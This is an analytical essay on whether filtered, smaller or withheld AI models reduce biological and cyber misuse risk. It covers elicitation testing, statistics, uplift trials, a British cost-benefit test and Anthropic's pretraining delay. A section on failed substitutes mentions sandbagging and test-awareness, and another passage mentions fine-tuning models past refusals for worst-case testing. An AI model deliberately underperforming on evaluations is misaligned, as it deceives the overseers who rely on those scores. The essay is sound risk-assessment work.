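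A capable general model can also help build a specialised one. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a safe, non-agentic general AI write training data for a narrow model in a carefully chosen domain. Mythos 5 has designed and trained a small model for recognising cells. A developer who wants to avoid creating a new frontier model would have to use an older one, or rely on human experts and measured data, as AlphaFold's developers did.

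## Testing whether the substitute is less dangerous

A developer can be wrong about how dangerous any of these substitutes is. The filter may have missed the documents that mattered, or the model may have regained a withheld skill. Testers therefore have to try hard to show that the substitute is dangerous, because a weak test can give a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do.

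| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Write down the hazard, the tests and the pass mark before seeing any scores | Choosing the test on which the substitute looks best |
| Test a version that doesn't refuse | Mistaking unwillingness for inability |
| Allow search, documents, software tools and plenty of time | Testing the model alone when its users will have more |
| Train the model further in the hazardous domain | Mistaking hidden knowledge for missing knowledge |
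| Run the same tests on an unfiltered twin, on models already available and on people with no model | Crediting the substitute with a difference that has another cause |
| Measure the lost benefit on real users' tasks | Overlooking losses that general benchmarks miss |
| Repeat when tools and methods improve | Relying on an outdated result |

The pass mark has to be set before testing because results vary so much between tests. Using Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5 appeared to remove between 1% and 69% of Mythos 5's added cyber risk, depending on the test.

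### Refusals, tools and further training

Most companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the released version can score badly on a test it could pass if it answered. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts, who had scored about 20%.

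*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology and software skills, leaves refusals out of the score, but that doesn't correct for their effect. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 75% if the refusals are left out and 30% if they count as wrong, and neither figure measures how it would have done on the 60. A "helpful-only" version, which has no training to refuse, answers all 100. Anthropic included such a version in its biological tests of Opus 5, along with several snapshots from training, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of snapshots, so a fair comparison between two models needs the same number for both.

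Which tools matter depends on the hazard. Web browsing helped gpt-oss considerably in biology but hardly at all in hacking, where it gave the model useful information in only 4% of attempts. For exploits, the software that organises the model's work can matter more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that apart from Mythos Preview, only one model on the ExploitBench leaderboard took full control of the target program. It did so for two of 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary system built around it, so a tester without that system would have recorded none.

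*LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology research tasks, reports results both with and without tools such as web search and code execution. Testers of a filtered model should do the same, because the gap between the two scores shows how much of the missing knowledge a user can supply. They should also raise the limits on time and tokens until the score stops improving. The UK AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt when it tested Opus 5, and still thought more would probably have helped.

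Adversarial fine-tuning then tests whether the capability is missing or only hidden. The results are most useful as a curve showing how much of the capability returns with each amount of further training, compared with the same curve for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. A single point on the curve can mislead. For example, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of such training, but nobody knows whether they would have resisted 100,000. If a model is available only through a service with safeguards, the curve estimates what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

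### What to compare the substitute with

An unfiltered twin shows what the filter or the omission changed, existing models show what the release would add, and people without a model show how much AI helps in the first place. Here are some invented scores on one hazardous task:

| Who attempts the task | Score |
|---|---|
| People with only the internet | 20 |
| People with the best model already available | 45 |
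| People with the substitute | 50 |
| People with the unfiltered frontier model | 70 |

If risk rose linearly with the scores, the substitute would remove (70 − 50) / (70 − 45) = 80% of the added risk relative to existing models, or (70 − 50) / (70 − 20) = 40% relative to the internet alone. The 80% figure is the share of risk removed, because R_0 includes existing models.

The internet-only group is still worth the expense. If each new model scores five points above the last, ten releases add 50 points, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. Wallace and colleagues warn about such a gradual rise in open-weight models, and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

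Testers also need to try at least as hard to make the substitute dangerous as they do with the comparison models. Otherwise, the substitute may look safer only because they put less effort into it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed much of this procedure before it published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

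Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

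On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The version fine-tuned for hacking barely improved and stayed below o3. None of the models completed any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints.

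The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that neither version had reached High capability, and OpenAI released the model.

The researchers gave the other open models no extra training, so the comparison with them probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because it depends on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below High capability, and gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

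The study may also have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so the study doesn't show how well the filter would withstand an attacker who did.

OpenAI also had no unfiltered version of its model, gpt-oss, to compare it with. The closest substitute was o4-mini, which performed about as well on general benchmarks. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology text roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The researchers expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology, but it wasn't. This is only weak evidence against stricter filters, because the two models differ in other ways and halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it.

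In 2025, OpenAI rated all the models in the study as below High capability in cybersecurity. A year later, it treated even GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, as High in both domains. Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Later agents are much better at this kind of work, as Opus 5's results on the UK institute's networks show.

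The gpt-oss weights haven't changed, but attackers can now combine them with better tools and training methods. The models it is compared with have also improved, so gpt-oss may add less risk today than it did at release, even if an attacker can do more with it. Developers should repeat a study like this whenever someone finds a better way to elicit the capability. The results may come too late to withdraw an open-weight model, but they can still inform decisions about the next release.

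### Measuring the lost benefit

General benchmarks can miss tasks that a substitute does badly. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory protocols during real experiments, and asked nine models to make the same changes. Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. But on Anthropic's test of finding errors in protocols, Opus 5 had scored slightly below the smaller Sonnet 5. A developer who used only the error-finding test might conclude that a laboratory would lose nothing by switching to a weaker model.

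OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar test, with 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. Real data includes failed experiments and ambiguous images, which a benchmark built from published figures may leave out. Realistic tasks can also be much harder. Models' accuracy on *LABBench2* was 26% to 46% lower than on an older version with less realistic questions.

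For a filtered model, the most informative tasks come from people who work close to the forget domain, such as vaccine researchers. Testers could give them unlabeled answers from the substitute and its unfiltered twin, then record which answers were usable and how long the work took. An average over all users would hide a large loss to this small group.

### How many attempts a test needs

Any score from a limited number of attempts has a margin of error. For a large number n of independent attempts with a success rate p, the 95% interval is roughly

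p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits in 250 attempts, or 52.4%, so the interval is about 46% to 59%. This formula is inaccurate for small samples, such as Opus 5's eight successes in ten attempts on the UK institute's simulated company network, where an exact calculation gives an interval of about 44% to 97%.

The Firefox interval is too narrow, because the 250 attempts were five attempts at each of 50 types of crash. If one attempt at a crash succeeds, the others are more likely to succeed too. With m attempts per target and a correlation of r between them, the interval widens by a factor of

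√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

| Result | Correlation between attempts at a target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | not applicable | 44% to 97% |
| 131 of 250 | 0 | 46% to 59% |
| 131 of 250 | 0.5 | 42% to 63% |
| 131 of 250 | 1 | 39% to 66% |

Anthropic has not published the correlation, so the true interval could be any of the last three.

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to finish an attack, but they are too few to rank two models reliably. If two equally capable models had 14 successes between them, a gap at least as large as eight to six would occur about 63% of the time. With 11 successes between them, a gap at least as large as eight to three would still occur about 7% of the time. Testers would need about 80 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 80% from one of 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is eight billion tokens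 for each model.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the Firefox test. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 attempts, and the two models' success rates differ by 36 percentage points. The interval for that difference is about 29 to 43 points if the attempts were independent, and about 20 to 52 points if all five attempts at each crash always gave the same result. The test covers only one old version of one browser.

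A score of zero also needs an interval, especially for a substitute that is supposed to lack a skill. The highest success rate p that is reasonably consistent with no successes in n attempts comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. Sonnet 5's 410 failures on ExploitBench lower that limit to about 0.7% if the attempts were independent, but only to 7% if they amount to one attempt at each of the 41 flaws.

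Chance can also determine whether a model's score passes a threshold. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of them. A slightly unlucky run would have put it below 0.80, so a developer shouldn't base a decision on so small a difference.

### Why scores are not risk

A test score measures one part of what a harmful project needs. The expected harm also depends on how many people try, whether they can complete the other steps, and how much damage a successful attempt does. If a step outside the test stops nearly everyone, halving the score may hardly reduce the harm.

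In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

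Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have had any effect from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered version would probably take even more people, since the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between using a model and not using one.

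Other results from the trial suggest the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating this estimate as a worst case for frontier models.

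Language models helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. On one virology test, experts scored 22%, novices with language models 28%, and recent models alone 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, so a trial of novices could underestimate how much the models would help other users.

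Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the DNA assembly task with a colleague and found, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that many participants had failed before laboratory skill mattered. This is a good reason to doubt that laboratory skill will stop most would-be attackers, whatever a model knows. Of the 60 people with language models who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

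Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants. Jia, Bostock and Mak also argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity experts shouldn't rely heavily on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Automation could lower the barrier further. *ABC-Bench* describes an OpenAI model that wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA.

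The trial suggests that a mid-2025 model may have added little to the risk from novices. If so, a filter could have removed little of that risk. This may not be true of a 2026 model. The best way to find out would be a new trial comparing groups that use a filtered model, the same model without the filter, or only the internet, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Signs of a failed substitute

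Any of these results should make a developer doubt that the substitute is safer, even if its main score is low:

- The hazardous score jumps when the model has documents or tools. The developer should then treat the higher score as the real one, unless it can control what every user gives the model.
- The capability returns after a little further training. If the substitute relearns the subject almost as fast as its unfiltered twin, the developer should assume that a thief would get both models' abilities. Ordinary training on harmless data can also restore a capability, as it did with the unlearned version of Qwen3.5.
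- The hazardous score rises with general ability from one version to the next, as it did across the three Claude models without targeted cyber training. The omission may still be slowing the rise, but each new version needs its own test.
- The test no longer separates models that differ in other ways, as happened with CyberGym. A test can also be too hard, like OpenAI's simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints.
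- The model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5, but the model did show an elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models. Sandbagging is especially hard to notice in a substitute, because the developer expects a low hazardous score and has little reason to question one. If a small amount of further training raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability all along.

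## Weighing the substitute against full training and no training

Tests can show roughly how much less dangerous a substitute is, but not whether the difference is worth the sacrifice. A developer might give up a lot of useful ability to remove a small risk, or accept a serious risk to save a little money. British safety law has a test for such choices that deliberately favours safety.

### The test of gross disproportion

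In 1949, the Court of Appeal ruled in Edwards v. National Coal Board on whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. The court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, still applies this test when it judges whether a company has reduced its risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

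The comparison can be written as a ratio:

disproportion = cost of the measure / harm the measure avoids

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company would reject a measure if this ratio is above one. Under the British test, the company must still adopt the measure unless the ratio is far above one. HSE has no formula for how far, but its guidance gives rules of thumb. According to HSE, its nuclear safety division starts from figures that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

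A factor of 10 is a reasonable starting point for a frontier model, because the worst outcomes would fall on the public and could kill many people at once. HSE thinks these judgements should reflect how much more society fears one accident that kills ten people than ten accidents that kill one each. HSE wrote its rules for workplaces such as mines and factories, so AI developers can borrow the method but are not legally required to use it.

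HSE also doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument against a safety measure, and a company can't use one to avoid established good practice. A practice isn't necessarily good just because everyone in an industry follows it. For example, most frontier developers already do some filtering, but they have published too little about it to treat it as a standard.

### What counts as the cost of a substitute

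HSE counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, plus any lost productivity and temporary shutdowns, minus any savings. It ignores whether the company can afford the measure or the project would still be profitable. Under the same rule, a small developer couldn't refuse to filter its data just because it had less money than its rivals.

The largest drawback of a substitute is usually the benefit that people lose. HSE counts only the company's own sacrifice, but most of the benefit of an AI model may go to its users and to others, such as patients who get a drug sooner. Including their losses makes the total sacrifice larger than it would be under HSE's method. Leaving them out would be hard to justify, though, when the harm also falls mostly on people outside the company.

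The substitute may also require a second training run. Filtering data before pretraining takes little compute (under 1% of the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*), but a developer that has already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to start again. HSE similarly distinguishes between new and existing plants, because adding a safety measure later often costs more than designing it in.

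HSE spreads one-off costs over the period a measure is in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second run costs 30 units, and that each year the filtered model loses 2 units of benefit and avoids 3 units of harm. If the model stays in use for one year, the ratio of costs to harm avoided is (30 + 2) / 3, or 10.7. If it stays in use for two years, the ratio is (15 + 2) / 3, or 5.7. With a factor of 10 as the limit, the developer would have to retrain only in the two-year case. Flagship models now have successors within months, so once the first run is over, retraining with a filter will often cost too much to be required.

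Delay also reduces a model's benefit, because people start getting it later. A model that adds 40 units of benefit a year loses about 4.6 units if it arrives six weeks late. A substitute can arrive late if it needs a new data pipeline or longer testing.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Harm and benefit are in the same unit, which could be billions of pounds a year, and each model is assumed to have the safeguards its developer would normally use.

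| Option | Yearly harm | Yearly benefit | Share of risk removed | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 10 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Filtered model | 7 | 98 | 50% | 95% |
| Smaller model | 6 | 80 | 67% | 50% |
| No training | 4 | 60 | 100% | 0% |

Subtracting harm from benefit puts the filtered model first with 91, just ahead of full training with 90. The smaller model has 74 and no training has 56. The test of gross disproportion gives more weight to safety, so it could require the developer to go further than the filter:

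| Change | Benefit lost | Harm avoided | Cost per unit of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training to filtered model | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Filtered model to smaller model | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Filtered model to no training | 38 | 3 | 12.7 |

With a factor of 10, the developer has to filter the data but doesn't have to go further. Filtering would be worthwhile even without a bias towards safety, because the harm it avoids is greater than the benefit it gives up.

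The answer would change if the developer compared every option with full training. The smaller model would then give up 20 / 4, or 5 units of benefit per unit of harm avoided, and no training would give up 40 / 6, or 6.7. Both are below 10. HSE says that when several options pass the test, the company should choose the one with the lowest remaining risk, so the developer would have to train nothing. But this comparison doesn't show that giving up the first 2 units of benefit removes half of the added risk, while removing the other half means giving up another 38.

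HSE's guidance supports starting from the filtered model. It normally compares each option with the present situation, but for an installation still being built, it starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. A model that nobody has trained yet is similar, and a filter that costs 0.67 per unit is clearly practicable. Someone opposed to frontier AI could reply that the present situation is a world without the new model. On that view, the developer is asking to create a hazard, and a test for choosing safety measures can't show that the developer should be allowed to.

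HSE says it could not reject a design if the "very essence" of the business depended on it, though it expects such cases to be rare. A company founded to build frontier models might use this argument against a demand to train nothing. The company would have trouble using it against a demand to filter, because a filtered model can still be at the frontier in nearly every subject.

The example also shows why a developer who wants to train benefits from a good substitute. Without one, the only alternative to full training would be no training, at a cost of 6.7 per unit, and under a factor of 10 the developer would have to stop. The filter removes enough risk that the cost of stopping becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk that remains.

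### How errors in the tests change the answer

If the filter works only half as well as expected, it prevents 1.5 units of harm instead of 3, and the filtered model causes 8.5 units of harm a year.

| Change | Cost per unit if the filter works | Cost per unit if it works half as well |
|---|---|---|
| Full training to filtered model | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Filtered model to smaller model | 18 | 7.2 |
| Filtered model to no training | 12.7 | 8.4 |

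The filter is still worth having, but it is no longer enough on its own, because both of the more cautious options now cost less than 10 per unit. HSE's preference for the lowest remaining risk would lead the developer to train nothing. The developer might argue for the smaller model instead, because moving from the smaller model to no training costs exactly 10 per unit.

The best option changes if the filtered model's harm reaches 7.8, which would mean the filter removes 37% of the added risk instead of 50%. No published test could reliably distinguish those two figures. *Deep Ignorance* measured the effect of a single filter with two formats of the same biology test, and the results differed by more than 13 percentage points. An error that would look minor in a table of benchmark results could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong option.

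Errors in the benefit estimate matter too. If the filtered model's benefit were below 90 instead of 98, the more cautious options would again give up less than 10 in benefit per unit. The loss to specialists who work close to the filtered subject could be that large.

The total amount of harm is even harder to estimate than the share a substitute removes. If all four harm figures were 27% too low, the calculation would require not training at all, even with a filter that worked as expected. Estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of ten. The calculation can't settle a dispute between people that far apart, but it can show them what their disagreement depends on.

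The choice of factor also changes the answer. With a factor of 2 or 3, the developer only has to filter, even if the filter works half as well as expected. With a factor of 20, it would have to forgo training altogether, even if the filter worked as planned. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they use a calculation to reject a safety measure. The range of results from these tests is more useful than a single ratio, so a developer who reports only the ratio leaves out the most useful part of the analysis.

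### Misuse that moves to other models

The 4 units of harm under no training include misuse of models available today but not of models that rivals will release later. If a share s of the people who would have misused the developer's model misuse a rival's later model instead, withholding the capability prevents only a fraction (1 − s) of the misuse it seemed to prevent.

If a factory installs a fan that blows fumes away from its workers and towards the public, the UK's Health and Safety Executive subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to the workers. A developer should likewise subtract the misuse that moves to other companies' models from the benefit of training a narrower or less capable model.

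Accidents with the developer's own model needn't move. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, came from OpenAI's own testing. The harm a measure avoids is therefore

harm avoided = (1 − s) × misuse avoided + accidents avoided

In the example, suppose that misuse causes 4 of the 6 units of harm added by full training and accidents cause the other 2. The filter avoids 3 units of misuse and no accidents. If half of that misuse moves elsewhere, the filter avoids only 1.5 units and its cost rises from 0.67 to 1.3 per unit. The cost would exceed 10 per unit only if more than 93% of that misuse moved elsewhere. A low-cost filter is therefore worth using even if most would-be attackers can eventually find another model.

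Stopping is more complicated, because users can move too. Compared with the filtered model, no training avoids 1 unit of misuse and 2 units of accidents and loses 38 units of benefit. Here is what happens if half the misuse moves to rivals:

| What moves to rivals | Benefit lost | Harm avoided | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the misuse | 38 | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| Half the misuse and half the lost benefit | 19 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
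| The same, and rivals have 1 more unit of accidents | 19 | 1.5 | 12.7 |

Rivals can strengthen the case for stopping. If they supply much of the benefit a developer's model would have provided, the world loses less when that developer stops, and the developer still avoids its own accidents. But this advantage disappears if the rivals grow faster and have more accidents themselves. People who discuss competition often count the misuse that shifts to rivals but not the benefits that shift too, which makes every form of restraint look less effective than it may be.

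### How far behind open-weight models are

People who want to misuse AI would most likely turn to open-weight models, because they can remove the safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. The gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

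In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that the four-month estimate comes from 70 separate tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 from February on these tasks. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated networks. The institute considers it weaker evidence because there were fewer scenarios, and it isn't clear whether the open models lacked hacking skill or just couldn't sustain a long plan.

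Newer estimates don't settle whether the gap is still shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general capability and put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. Because these studies use different tests, the differences between their results don't establish a trend.

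Individual tests can show a smaller gap. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. Mythos Preview had been in limited release since April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so the limited release kept a similar level of skill at producing exploits from the public for only about four months. Both models were far behind Mythos 5.

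The effect on a filter depends on how long the developer needs it to work. In the worst case, all the misuse moves to an open-weight model as soon as an equally capable one comes out. The filter in the example then prevents 3 units of misuse a year until that date and none afterwards, but it still removes 2 units of benefit every year.

| Lag of open-weight models | Misuse avoided | Cost per unit over one year | Cost per unit over two years |
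|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 1.75 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Even with a four-month lag, it would take five years for the cost to reach 10 per unit. The developer could also reconsider the filter for each new model. Losing 18 or 38 units of benefit by using a substitute would be much harder to justify if the protection against misuse lasted only a few months.

Not all misuse will move as soon as the weights are public. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) describes a Mozilla report in which the suggested setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Someone without such hardware could pay a hosting company, but the company might notice the misuse. Criminal groups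 with enough money could avoid this by renting the hardware and running the model themselves.

Closed rivals catch up faster. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If one company declined to train a model, legitimate users could soon find a replacement. The replacement would be less useful to attackers, because closed rivals usually have their own safeguards.

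Most of these lags are measured between public releases. A developer chooses a filter before pretraining, which can be many months before release. If the risk includes theft, the protection therefore begins earlier than the published figures imply. The UK AI Security Institute describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. If they fix important software in that time, the benefit lasts after the open-weight models catch up.

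### Whether a cautious developer should stay at the frontier

Supporters of substitutes argue that these models keep most of a frontier model's value. This is plausible for ordinary work, but harder to defend if the frontier model's main benefit would come from research near the hazardous subject.

The main argument for staying ahead is that someone else will build powerful AI anyway. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says that if such AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a careful company if, for example, things have an 80% chance of going well when that company moves quickly but only a 60% chance when another company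 does.

His conclusion depends on the assumption that the others would carry on regardless. Suppose instead that they would also stop with probability q, and that things would then have a 90% chance of going well (an invented figure). The careful company should stop if

0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

This is true when q is above two-thirds. Few people would put the chance that high for a company acting without warning, but an agreement or a law could raise it considerably.

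The argument about rivals is much stronger against training a small model or not training at all than against filtering. A developer that removes hazardous biology from its data can still compete in programming, mathematics and office work, so it isn't giving up the frontier. It may lose biology customers to a rival that doesn't filter.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks one company should stop capabilities research even without an agreement. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying in August 2026 that it wasn't rational for anyone at a frontier company to be doing this research. He thought the danger was great enough to justify stopping, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to do the same. He added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. thezvi didn't agree that things had reached that point, but was much less confident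 about this than two weeks earlier.

If Irving is right about the danger, filtering out biology or hacking would not be enough, because the risk comes from losing control of a generally capable model. The worked example leads to the same conclusion if accidents add 20 units of harm instead of 2. The filtered model then causes 25 units of harm, and not training a model would avoid 21 of them at a cost of 38, or about 1.8 per unit. The developer would have to stop under even the lowest of HSE's factors, unless rivals would cause similar accidents in its place. A smaller model might help if it were far below the level of capability at which loss of control becomes likely, but nobody knows where that level is.

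Limits that apply to every company would weaken the argument about rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's loss data. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stay within such a limit while training a model to be much better at hacking, so a shared limit on loss wouldn't replace tests for specific hazards.

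### Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining

Anthropic chose a different kind of restraint, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November 2026. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he says the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He says no incident prompted the delay.

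The company had also paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its safety classifiers, and had limited the use of one model inside the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats all of this as one six-week delay to a release, but the six weeks in the quoted passage refer to pretraining. Unlike a delay to pretraining, a delay to release leaves a finished model inside the company.

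Anthropic still intends to train the more capable model, so this delay isn't a substitute, but the earlier example can be used to compare their effects. Delaying full training by six weeks gives up about 4.6 units of benefit and postpones about 0.7 units of harm, a loss of 6.7 units of benefit per unit of harm postponed. If the company uses the time to reduce the next year's harm from 10 to 9, it avoids 1.7 units of harm in total, and the benefit lost per unit falls to 2.7. Most of a delay's value therefore depends on how the developer uses the time. The filter still gives up less benefit per unit of harm avoided in this example, but it does nothing about alignment.

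Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens already moved. That makes it more likely the company will use the time well. But smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to recover some, though far from all, of the lost time. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

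Outsiders cannot check the dates of Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. The company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing on 26 October. The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. A substitute is somewhat easier to check, at least after release, because outsiders can test what the model knows and can do.

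Six weeks is a long time if a leading model typically keeps its lead for seven, but Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

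thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such AI safely, or why he thinks the company would notice if it couldn't. This is the most important gap in the case for a short delay. Better security has a fairly clear goal, and six weeks might achieve a good part of it. If nobody knows how to align a much more capable model, six more weeks are unlikely to be enough.

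### Combining a substitute with classifiers and restricted access

A developer doesn't have to choose between a substitute and other safeguards. HSE tells companies to adopt the option or combination of options with the lowest remaining risk, as long as the cost isn't grossly disproportionate. The combination can be worthwhile because safeguards fail in different ways. Here is an invented example for biological misuse, in which classifiers block 80% of misuse through the company's service and a filter removes half of all misuse:

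| Safeguards | Misuse through the service | Misuse of stolen weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Classifiers | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Filter | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Filter and classifiers | 7 | 15 | 22 |

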